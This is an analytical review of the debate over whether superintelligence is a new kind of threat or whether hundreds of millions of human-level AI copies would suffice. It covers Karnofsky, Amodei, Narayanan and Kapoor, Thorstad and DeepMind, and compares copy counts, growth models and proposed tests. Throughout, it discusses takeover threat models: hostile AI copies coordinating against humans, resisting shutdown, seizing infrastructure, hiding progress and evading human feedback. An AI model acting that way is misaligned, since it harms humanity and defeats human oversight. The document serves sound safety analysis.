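| *Counting AGIs* | One developer, 2030 | Computing power of a brain | 22 million |
| *Counting AGIs* | One developer, 2030 | A larger model on 2024 chips | 20 to 225 million |
| *Counting AGIs* | One developer, 2030 | Running costs stay at GPT-4's level | 6.1 billion |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI, 2025 | Tokens in a working day | 7 million |
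| Li and Bye | World output, 2025–2027 | Best models of 2026 | Tens to hundreds of millions |
| Li and Bye | World output, 2025–2027 | A cheaper model | 1.9 billion |

Most of the disagreement is about how much computing power each copy needs. *Counting AGIs* estimates that a single developer in 2030 could run between about 8,000 and 6.1 billion copies, depending on the method. The lowest figures come from the method its authors find least convincing, and the other three all give about 20 million or more. But even those could be too high. Models can often do better work if they produce more tokens before answering, and the first AI to match a person might need to produce a thousand times as many tokens as the person would. The same hardware would then do only a thousandth as much work. Tom Davidson, whose research on the pace of AI progress *Counting AGIs* draws on, similarly argues that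 developers will first reach human level by using a great deal of computing power for each copy, so the AI workforce will start out smaller than the human one.

### How fast the population could grow

A small initial population of human-level AIs might grow quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of copies could grow 25-fold a year if their ability stayed the same. A factor of 10 would come from running each copy more efficiently and a factor of 2.5 from additional hardware.

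The factor of ten rests mainly on prices. In late 2022, a million tokens from GPT-3.5 cost $20. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04, or 500 times less. MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a weaker, theoretical reason. They assume that whatever makes training ten times more efficient also makes running a model about ten times cheaper. But a rule for language models in their footnote implies that running costs fall only with the square root of the gain in training efficiency. By that rule, each year running a model would become about 3.2 times cheaper and the AI population would grow about eightfold.

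Their figure for hardware now looks low. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. However, we can't simply multiply 4.6 by ten, because getting more work out of each chip is one reason prices fall.

Suppose, as MacAskill and Moorhouse do, that the first AI population is equivalent to 100,000 expert human researchers. If it grew 25-fold a year, it would overtake the world's roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months and the entire human population in three and a half years. In their conservative scenario, a lack of electricity has stopped training runs from getting larger, and AI research effort grows fivefold a year. It would then reach the same milestones in about three years and seven years. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

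A population of strictly human-level copies would probably grow more slowly than this, because developers can also use the gains to run better models. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that companies tend to use models close to the best available. Karnofsky's case is clearest if developers consistently choose more copies over more capable models, but they have so far shown little sign of doing so.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

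Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a similar population. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" of millions of copies of one model, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Like Karnofsky, he assumes they run on the hardware used to train the model. Each million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, so a few million would match Karnofsky's number.

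Amodei then asks how a national security adviser should view 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He writes that they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", either militarily or through influence and control, if they chose to. He thinks a competent official would call them perhaps the most serious national security threat in a century.

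But each of these geniuses is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and together they would far exceed large groups of human experts, so Amodei's country is closer to a superintelligence than to a population of human-level AIs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario for the near future, describes an even more powerful population. It projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If either population overpowered us, we could not tell whether its numbers alone would have been enough.

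One part of Amodei's argument does apply to human-level AI. He notes that people have worried about countries such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union dominating the world, and the citizens of those countries were no cleverer than anyone else. However, both countries had armies and factories from the start, and both still failed. Amodei replies that AIs could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build their own robots. He also points out that people already do a great deal for others they have never met. An executive can run a factory by email, for example, but only while the staff follow the executive's instructions.

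### Objections and replies

Karnofsky agrees that switching off hostile AIs would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. This is a reason not to rely on switching AIs off, though it is far from proof that doing so would fail. It would work best early on, while the copies occupy a few data centres and the economy can manage without them. Later, people would have to be sure enough of the danger to give up an enormous amount of useful work.

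Another hope is that rival AIs would keep each other in check, as rival countries do. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new military technology. He rejects it here because he assumes the AIs would side with each other against us, so that only the total strength of each side matters. Without that assumption, the reply is a good one. If four developers each ran the same number of copies and only one developer's copies turned hostile, the others would outnumber them three to one and be just as capable, since all the copies would be at the human level. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends heavily on whether AIs from different developers would act together, and he says little about how they would do this beyond noting that they could email each other.

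Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a developer might also have no spare hardware for hundreds of millions of copies. But Karnofsky expects people to create most of the copies because they are profitable, and copies that serve customers still count toward the population. The developer could still keep training new models. According to *Counting AGIs*, companies do best when they divide their computing power about evenly between training models and running them, so there should be roughly as much available for copies as for training.

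A commenter on *Counting AGIs* goes further, arguing that a company whose AI could do any remote job could turn computing power directly into revenue. It could then outbid every other customer of the cloud providers and keep buying until copies of its AI filled most of the world's hardware. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but the hardware would run human-level copies whoever won. On this view, we should estimate the number of copies by dividing all the world's computing power by what one copy needs, and Karnofsky's starting point, the computing power used for one training run, is too small.

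This works only if the copies have enough work to do, and Li and Bye worry that they may not. Even if companies used only a fifth of the new hardware for paid work, they would need to earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Weak demand might slow data centre construction, but it would also leave chips free for anyone who wanted to run more copies, which is the hardware overhang that Sotala feared. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers both supply and demand and concludes that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude.

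Finally, numbers may matter less than Karnofsky thinks. China and India each have more than four times as many people as his first population of copies, and neither could defeat the rest of the world. He can reply that his copies would be unusually skilled, would outnumber human researchers 32 to 1, and would soon number in the billions. But researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for experiments, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up research only about thirtyfold.

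Karnofsky also never says how many copies would be enough. He argues that a population comparable to humanity's would be a problem for civilisation, which is easy to accept if its members are hostile and united. His case would be more useful with an estimate of the smallest dangerous number, because people will have to decide how to handle human-level AI long before it has eight billion copies. A much smaller group might be able to do catastrophic harm, but its skills and its access to weapons or infrastructure would matter more than its size.

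### If the argument holds

If Karnofsky is right, the danger begins before any AI is smarter than the best human experts. We would still be at risk even if the intelligence explosion stalled or governments banned everything above the human level. *Counting AGIs* gives several reasons why AI might stay near that level for years, including a technical plateau, a deliberate pause, and a war over Taiwan that disrupts the chip supply. During such a period, the number of copies would largely determine how much AI changed the world. Ability test scores would then be a poor measure of the danger, since a hostile model is far more threatening in 300 million copies than in 300. Governments would also need to know how many copies the available hardware can run and what people have put them in charge of.

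This leaves open whether superintelligence would add a new threat. It could hardly produce a worse result than the one Karnofsky describes, in which humanity loses everything to human-level AIs. But it might produce that result with a few thousand copies instead of several hundred million, or even when defenders had far more copies. Limits on hardware and a balance between rival AIs could then fail to contain a superintelligence, even if they would contain human-level AI.

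## The case that the advantages are limited

Bostrom and Karnofsky both assume that minds with enough ability, or enough copies, can turn thought into power fairly directly. Other writers doubt this. They expect the digital advantages to make AI stronger gradually, and they think slow institutions, scarce materials and the time experiments take will determine how useful that strength is. Their critics and supporters often conflate the claim that superintelligence will not come quickly with the claim that it would not be a different threat if it came. These claims need separate arguments, because the speed of progress doesn't determine whether the result is quite unlike human-level AI or only a stronger version of it.

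### Firms and states as superhuman agents

Bach (2010) argued only for the second claim. Sotala reports that Bach thought AI would strengthen organisations that are already more powerful than any individual, without creating a new kind of agent. In the paper's title, Bach allows that a singularity may happen but denies that it is important. If Bach is right, people have lived for centuries with agents that no individual can match, and already have courts, elections and competition to restrain those agents.

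Sotala also argues that although organisations can use peer review to correct individual biases, working in a group creates other biases, such as groupthink, and small interest groups can take over an organisation's goals. These are good reasons to think that a firm of 10,000 people is much less than 10,000 times as capable as one person. But they are weaknesses of human organisations, and Bach was asking what happens when organisations acquire AI. A company staffed by fast copies that share their skills would avoid many of these weaknesses.

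Firms and states act through people, who can resign, leak documents or refuse an order, and this has restrained every organisation so far. An organisation of copies might contain nobody who would do any of these things. Bach's comparison makes this large change easy to overlook. But human-level copies would be enough to cause it, so it gives no reason to treat superintelligence as a further kind of threat.

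### AI as normal technology

The best-known recent defense of the view that these advantages are limited is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so their view allows for AI to be important. They object to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act for itself.

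In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded the debate. They replace intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Sotala (2012) similarly noted that an agent's ability to achieve its goals depends on its allies and resources as well as its mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how people might lose control of AI shows where they disagree with people who worry about superintelligence. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, those people treat a more capable model as a more powerful one, or as certain to become one. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation can stop capability from becoming power.

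They also reject the usual comparison between an AI and an unaided human brain. People owe their abilities largely to their tools, which now include AI, so a better AI can raise human performance too. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The idea of a system that far outperforms large groups of experts at nearly all intellectual work does not seem incoherent. To rule out such a system, they need to show that the best human teams are already close to the limit of possible performance on most intellectual work.

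Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In chess, huge amounts of calculation give a computer a decisive advantage. They think forecasting needs much less calculation, so a well-trained team's forecasts can be nearly as accurate as the data allows. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the savanna to have made humans as good at forecasting as any mind could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were not talking about biological limits, and that better polling or training could improve forecasts, but trained people could use both.

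Their point about forecasting is plausible wherever chance dominates, since no mind can work out what the evidence does not contain. *The Power of Intelligence* extends this reasoning by imagining a superintelligence whose computing power and memory are limited only by physics. If that mind could not do something, no weaker mind could. But two tasks are a small sample, and several of Bostrom's superpowers, including hacking and designing new technology, look more like chess, because the AI can search through many possibilities and test at least some of them.

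### Slow adoption

Most of the argument is about how technology spreads. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as a code editor. Early adopters learn to use the products, and finally people and organisations adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last may require new laws or the agreement of many people. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks are obvious.

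Narayanan and Kapoor support this with figures on use. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Instant access to AI therefore does not guarantee rapid change. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove external obstacles by redesigning itself. In the subtitle of another essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any level of capability will have sudden effects.

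The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the same source, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 started choosing the model automatically. A single company's product change therefore removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year.

A bigger difficulty is that slow adoption protects people mainly from harms that come with widespread use. Hospitals may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work. The hostile copies in Karnofsky's argument would not need hospitals to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That is true of a bad medical chatbot, but a sufficiently capable model with access to its developer's computers could be dangerous before its release.

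People may also hand over power to AI willingly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, describes an interview in which Narayanan pictures chief executives letting AI make most or all of their big decisions. The post questions how normal that would be. The executives would still have the legal authority, but if they could no longer judge the AI's advice, or could not realistically ignore it, its capability would have turned into power without any struggle. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that societies should prevent this, and they do describe their thesis as partly a prescription. But the limit on AI's power would then depend on people maintaining it, which is less reassuring than a limit that holds whatever they do.

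*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This objection is correct, because how fast a technology spreads doesn't determine what it can do once it has spread.

### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad questions growth in AI's intelligence, rather than its adoption. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he is willing to assume that AI may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good reason to expect self-improving AI to become orders of magnitude more intelligent soon afterwards. He gives five reasons for doubt.

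He first argues that anyone who predicts runaway growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence that it will continue. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, so many advocates assume growth that keeps accelerating. Such growth rarely lasts. A 1960 model fitted the history of world population well but predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

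Research also tends to get harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip grew eighteenfold. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Part of the decline comes from the large body of knowledge researchers must master, and he grants that AIs would be better at mastering it. But they would still have fewer easy discoveries left to make.

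Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. The steps that an AI cannot speed up limit the pace of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power supplies, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits are a related problem. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

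Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear performance gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

This last argument depends on the scale used to measure ability. In chess's Elo system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Someone worried about a contest between humans and AI would care more about the odds than the rating. Chalmers's percentage gains in intelligence also depend on the scale used.

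### What Thorstad says about Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns will stay high over many generations of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers, so Chalmers needs to separate intelligence from skill at design. These are strong objections, and the comparison supports the thesis less than Chalmers suggests.

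Bostrom's argument is more mathematical. He writes

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. If recalcitrance stays constant while the AI's contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets something faster by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Let *I* be the AI's intelligence, set to 1 when it contributes as much effort as all the people working on it. His assumptions then give

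d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*

The bracket adds the people's constant effort to the AI's, and the second *I* comes from falling recalcitrance. If people alone could double the AI's intelligence every 18 months, *k* is ln 2/18 per month. If the AI contributes too, its intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months. It reaches about a thousand times its starting level just before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18.

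To justify falling recalcitrance, Bostrom supposes that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, as Moore's law and better software might suggest. Thorstad rejects both assumptions. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Effort also grew eighteenfold. If improvement gets harder instead of easier, Bostrom's own equation produces slower than exponential growth.

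### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought answer him in *Rebooting the singularity* (2025). They separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when the hypothesized growth would occur.

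Progress in AI can accelerate even if research gets harder. Suppose each doubling of AI ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the amount of research that AIs can do. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, and any number of doublings would fit within four years. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the last, the second would take 18 months and progress would slow. Progress therefore accelerates only if the amount of research AIs can do grows faster than the difficulty of research, and economists have tried to measure which grows faster. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a similar conclusion with a full economic model. They find that automating research offsets diminishing returns and also increases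 the benefits that one field of research brings to others.

The argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives two conditions for growth to become infinite in a finite time: the gains from successive generations must add up to infinity, and the times taken to build them must add up to a finite total. The four-year example meets both, but only because the doublings eventually take less than a second. In practice, someone has to train each model and perhaps build new chips for it. Forethought, which published the work, expects accelerating growth to end when the time per generation can't shrink any further.

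That rules out infinite growth but still allows a lot of growth. If no doubling in the example could take less than six months, a thousandfold improvement would take just under six years instead of just under four. Some of the advocates Thorstad cites posit an intelligence only a hundred to a thousand times the human level. The numbers are not a forecast, because *ability* in this example is as vague as *intelligence* in Chalmers's, but they show that people could have very little time to prepare even if Thorstad is right about every curve that shoots up to infinity. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the same middle position. It calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but describes it as credible that self-improvement could, within a short time, change what models can do in ways that matter for safety.

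The weakest assumption in *Rebooting the singularity* may be that doubling effective compute doubles the amount of research. A reader objected that new employees bring different ideas and training, while copies are identical. One of the paper's two authors replied with the example of an imaginary engineer, Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can retrain in a new field. The reader thought a few copies would help, but that a company of only Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots everywhere. Sotala found groupthink to be one of the weaknesses of human organisations, and identical copies could make it worse. That would reduce the benefit of having many copies, but it doesn't show that the benefit stops at any particular point.

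### Two claims, and the evidence of 2026

| Writer | Will superintelligence be slow to arrive? | Would it be the same kind of threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | Makes no claim that it will | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | Yes for the foreseeable future, but they leave what follows open |
| Thorstad | Yes, if it arrives at all | Doubts godlike powers, but does not argue that the threat would be the same |

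Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about the distant future than their title suggests. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have thought usefully about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, takes them to mean that laws against superintelligence would be premature because such laws would aim at the wrong targets. This is advice about when to act, and it does not imply that superintelligence would be harmless.

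Thorstad's discussion of risk unintentionally supports the view that superintelligence is a different threat. He argues that without rapid growth an AI would have rivals, people would have time to respond, and it might lack the superpowers Bostrom describes. Hacking, money and influence might then not be enough to destroy humanity, and he points out that even the deliberate misuse of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short. This is a fair challenge to Karnofsky. But if human-level abilities are too weak to end civilisation and superpowers are strong enough, superintelligence would pose a danger that human-level AI does not.

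His standard is also very high, since it requires extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count anything about as bad as 100 million deaths as catastrophic. They too doubt that the first country to build highly capable AI could dominate all the others, but they consider a takeover by such AI a credible risk. Obstacles that prevent total domination may do little to prevent a disaster about as bad as 100 million deaths.

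The most impressive AI results of 2026 are weaker evidence against these writers than they may seem. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems counts against anyone who expected AI to stall well below human experts in mathematics, but Thorstad made no such prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of their view. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI (2026) that AI cannot be a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that he is confusing progress in capability with progress in power.

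Growth in computing power fits Thorstad's argument less well. He expected physical limits to slow hardware, but DeepMind estimates that effective compute is still growing very fast. Much of that growth comes from spending, which cannot keep rising at this rate for long, so his argument may not hold until the next decade.

The use of AI in AI research matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to speed up their own research, creating a feedback loop. People are still part of that loop, so it is not yet the self-improvement Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

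## How a difference in kind could be told from a difference in degree

In that footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor say in advance what would change their minds, but few others in this debate do. It would be better if more did, because otherwise the same event can support almost any view. Suppose ten million copies of an AI designed a new vaccine in a month. Bostrom could attribute this to a superior mind, Karnofsky could attribute it to the number of copies, and Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that regulators still had to approve the vaccine.

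### Three tests

The substitution test is whether enough human-level copies, running fast enough, could do whatever a superintelligence does. The test needs limits on time and hardware because, as the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*, trying a vast number of possible solutions may eventually work without much intelligence. With unlimited time, human-level copies could write out every weapon design of a given length, though they would still have to recognise one that worked. A useful version of the test limits the number and speed of the copies to what real hardware could support, and requires them to finish while the result still matters. If they could do so but needed a thousand times as many chips as a superintelligence, then superintelligence would pose the same danger with less hardware, which is a difference in degree.

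The defence test is whether measures that stop human-level copies would also stop a superintelligence. One measure is human feedback, in which people penalise a model during training when they notice it misbehaving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that this will quickly become unreliable once AI can misbehave in ways people do not notice or understand. But people might also fail to supervise 300 million human-level copies, because there would be too much to read. To isolate the effect of better thinking, we have to keep the number of copies, their speed and their access the same, and raise only the ability of each copy. The defenders also need the same tools in both cases, including AIs of their own.

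*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) shows how one might measure the effect of a defence. Luuk simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A highly intelligent agent deliberately picked the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random, while an ordinary one did so only 10% of the time. When tests were quick, the intelligent agent finished 8.6 times sooner. When some steps also needed slow authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times sooner, because waiting took up most of its time. However, no agent in the simulation could forge an authorisation or think of a hypothesis that was not on the list. The simulation therefore measured how much a defence slows a superintelligence if it holds, but not the harder question of whether it would hold.

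The warning test is whether the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence would be slow enough for people to observe and react to. Luuk counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. Whether a transition is slow enough depends on how long a response takes. Six months might be long enough for a company to stop a training run but too short for a legislature to pass a law. People also have to notice the transition. Genewein and colleagues doubt that we would recognise a superintelligence if we gave it only mundane tasks, and they note that nobody has a benchmark for general ability above the human level.

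If a difference in kind arrived slowly, people could still test their defences on intermediate systems and find out where those defences fail.

### DeepMind's threshold

Applying these tests requires a threshold for superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues give an unusually concrete one. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and accumulated culture of 2010. That is roughly as many people as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

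The 2010 date keeps the threshold from rising as better tools make people more capable. In the extreme case, people with the latest technology could match any superintelligence by building one and letting it do the work. They could not do that in ten years with the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as a system that does no better when a large group of people helps it. They rejected this because it might make the threshold much higher, and because it could suggest that people had become obsolete even though someone would still have to decide which results were worth having.

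They then argue that AI could cross their threshold without any copy becoming smarter than a person. If individual models stopped improving at the human level but computing power kept growing, developers could eventually run millions or billions of copies, each orders of magnitude faster than today. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that this would be the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

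Some arithmetic supports them. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. A million copies running at 20 times human speed would do the same amount in under four days. Even if the problem had to be solved one step at a time, so that extra copies didn't help, a single copy would do ten years of thinking in six months, which meets the tenfold requirement.

But the same amount of work isn't necessarily of the same quality. DeepMind defines human level as the median person's ability, and a million such people might never prove a theorem that one good mathematician could prove in a year. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the first human-level AI will probably be far above the median at many tasks. Genewein and colleagues still leave open which kinds of problem large groups of copies could solve, partly because identical copies may lack the variety of skills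 that helps human organisations. The scale argument makes it plausible that human-level copies could cross the threshold on many tasks, but superintelligence requires crossing it on nearly all tasks.

### One copy or the whole population

Whether human-level AI at scale is already superintelligence depends on what we compare with people. Karnofsky's 320 million copies are human-level AI if we compare one copy with one person, but the same copies doing the same things may be a superintelligence if we compare the whole population with a large group of experts. His scenario would then be an example of superintelligence defeating humanity, although he presents it as a danger that needs no superintelligence.

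This can make people seem to disagree when they don't. One person may say that human-level AI could take over the world, and another that only a superintelligence could, when both have the same population of copies in mind. The substitution and defence tests should therefore compare a population of human-level copies with a superintelligence whose individual copies think better than any person. Otherwise the substitution test would compare a population with itself, and human-level AI would pass by definition.

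There may never be a superintelligence that differs in kind from human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues discuss the hypothesis, which they call the abstraction barrier, that AI trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones. They think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real and nobody finds a way past it, each copy might stay near the human level while populations of copies became superintelligent through speed, memory and numbers, which would be a difference only in degree.

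A related test comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether an AI could discover general relativity with only the information Einstein had. Success would be strong evidence against the barrier. But Einstein was human, so it would not show that the AI could think in ways no person can.

### Why a smooth measure can hide a sharp change in danger

It is tempting to assume that if intelligence increases smoothly, danger must too. The best-known measure of machine intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues use to describe a continuum from human-level AI upwards, shows why this does not follow. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

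score of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

An environment here is any world or task that a computer could simulate, together with its rewards. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Simple environments count most because Legg and Hutter want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The definition is also difficult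 to turn into a test because no program can calculate K exactly, as Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

We would learn little about danger even from a perfect score of this kind, because a small advantage can decide a contest. Suppose an AI and its defenders have 1,001 independent encounters, such as attempts to break into different computers, and whoever wins the majority gains control. If the AI has a 45% chance of winning each encounter, its chance of winning the contest is less than one in a thousand. At 48% it is about 10%, at 52% about 90%, and at 55% more than 99.9%. A steady improvement of ten percentage points in the AI's skill therefore turns near-certain defeat into near-certain victory. Encounters in real conflicts aren't independent, since one success can make the next easier, but real conflicts can have similar tipping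 points.

Genewein and colleagues warn that some apparent leaps in AI ability may be artefacts of how researchers score their tests. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers can make gradual learning look sudden, but a struggle for control really does have an all-or-nothing result.

A tipping point does not establish a difference in kind, because more copies might also push the AI past it. If doubling the population raised the AI's chance in each encounter from 45% to 55%, the extra copies alone would produce the sharp change. There would be a difference in kind only if human-level copies reached a ceiling below the tipping point. If their chance in each encounter could never exceed 46%, for example, they would have less than a 1% chance of winning the contest however many there were, while a superintelligence at 55% would almost certainly win. Evidence about such ceilings would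 therefore be more useful than evidence about whether progress is smooth.

The formula can also give a dangerous ability almost no weight, because it gives less weight to more complex environments. Legg and Hutter note that the chess computer Deep Blue would score below a very simple learning program, because chess has little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A struggle for control of the world is far more complex than chess. If the shortest description of that struggle took even 1,000 bits, its weight would be about one in 10³⁰¹, so an AI could go from certain defeat to certain victory in it with almost no change in overall score.

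Danger also depends on an agent's knowledge and control, not just its intelligence. Luuk represents an agent's impact as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each ranges from 0 to 1. If knowledge and control are both 0.1, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases impact only from 0.11 to 0.12. If both are 1, the same increase raises impact from 2 to 3. The formula is only a sketch, and a more intelligent agent might find ways to gain knowledge and control. But it shows how giving an AI new permissions could suddenly make it much more dangerous, even if the model stays the same.

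### What each view predicts

The table puts the three views in their simplest form, though their supporters do not agree on every point.

| Test | A threat of its own kind | Large numbers are threat enough | The advantages are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: can human-level copies do the same things? | No. Some decisive tasks need better thinking | They can do enough to defeat humanity, even if a superintelligence could do more | Largely, because outside obstacles hold back both |
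| Defence: do the same measures stop both? | No. Measures that contain human-level copies fail against a superintelligence | Measures may fail against human-level copies already | Largely, if people maintain their institutions and security |
| Warning: is there time to react? | Perhaps very little, and an AI might hide its progress | Some, but the danger may come before superintelligence does | Yes, probably years or decades |

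Karnofsky could be right while Bostrom is also right about substitution, because they disagree mainly about how much ability a takeover requires. Comparing how well defences work against each kind of AI would separate their views better. If a measure reliably contained a large, hostile population of human-level copies but failed against a superintelligence, that would count against Karnofsky and support a difference in kind. If every measure failed against the human-level copies, Karnofsky would be right about the danger, but the test would not show whether superintelligence was worse.

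The warning test has different implications for people who otherwise agree. A slow passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would be a bigger problem for anyone who expects it to take days than for Chalmers, whose view it would not refute because he allows decades. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that if AI reaches the human level, it will probably move on to a weak form of superintelligence fairly smoothly. They add that self-improvement could make the passage much faster.

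### Where opposed speakers part ways

Tests can change minds only if people disagree about something evidence can settle. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies this using arguments that several language models extracted from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. The paper pairs optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and finds that the conclusions contradict each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. It then looks for the root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled the others.

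| Subject of the disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| What words mean | 4.0% | 5.5% |

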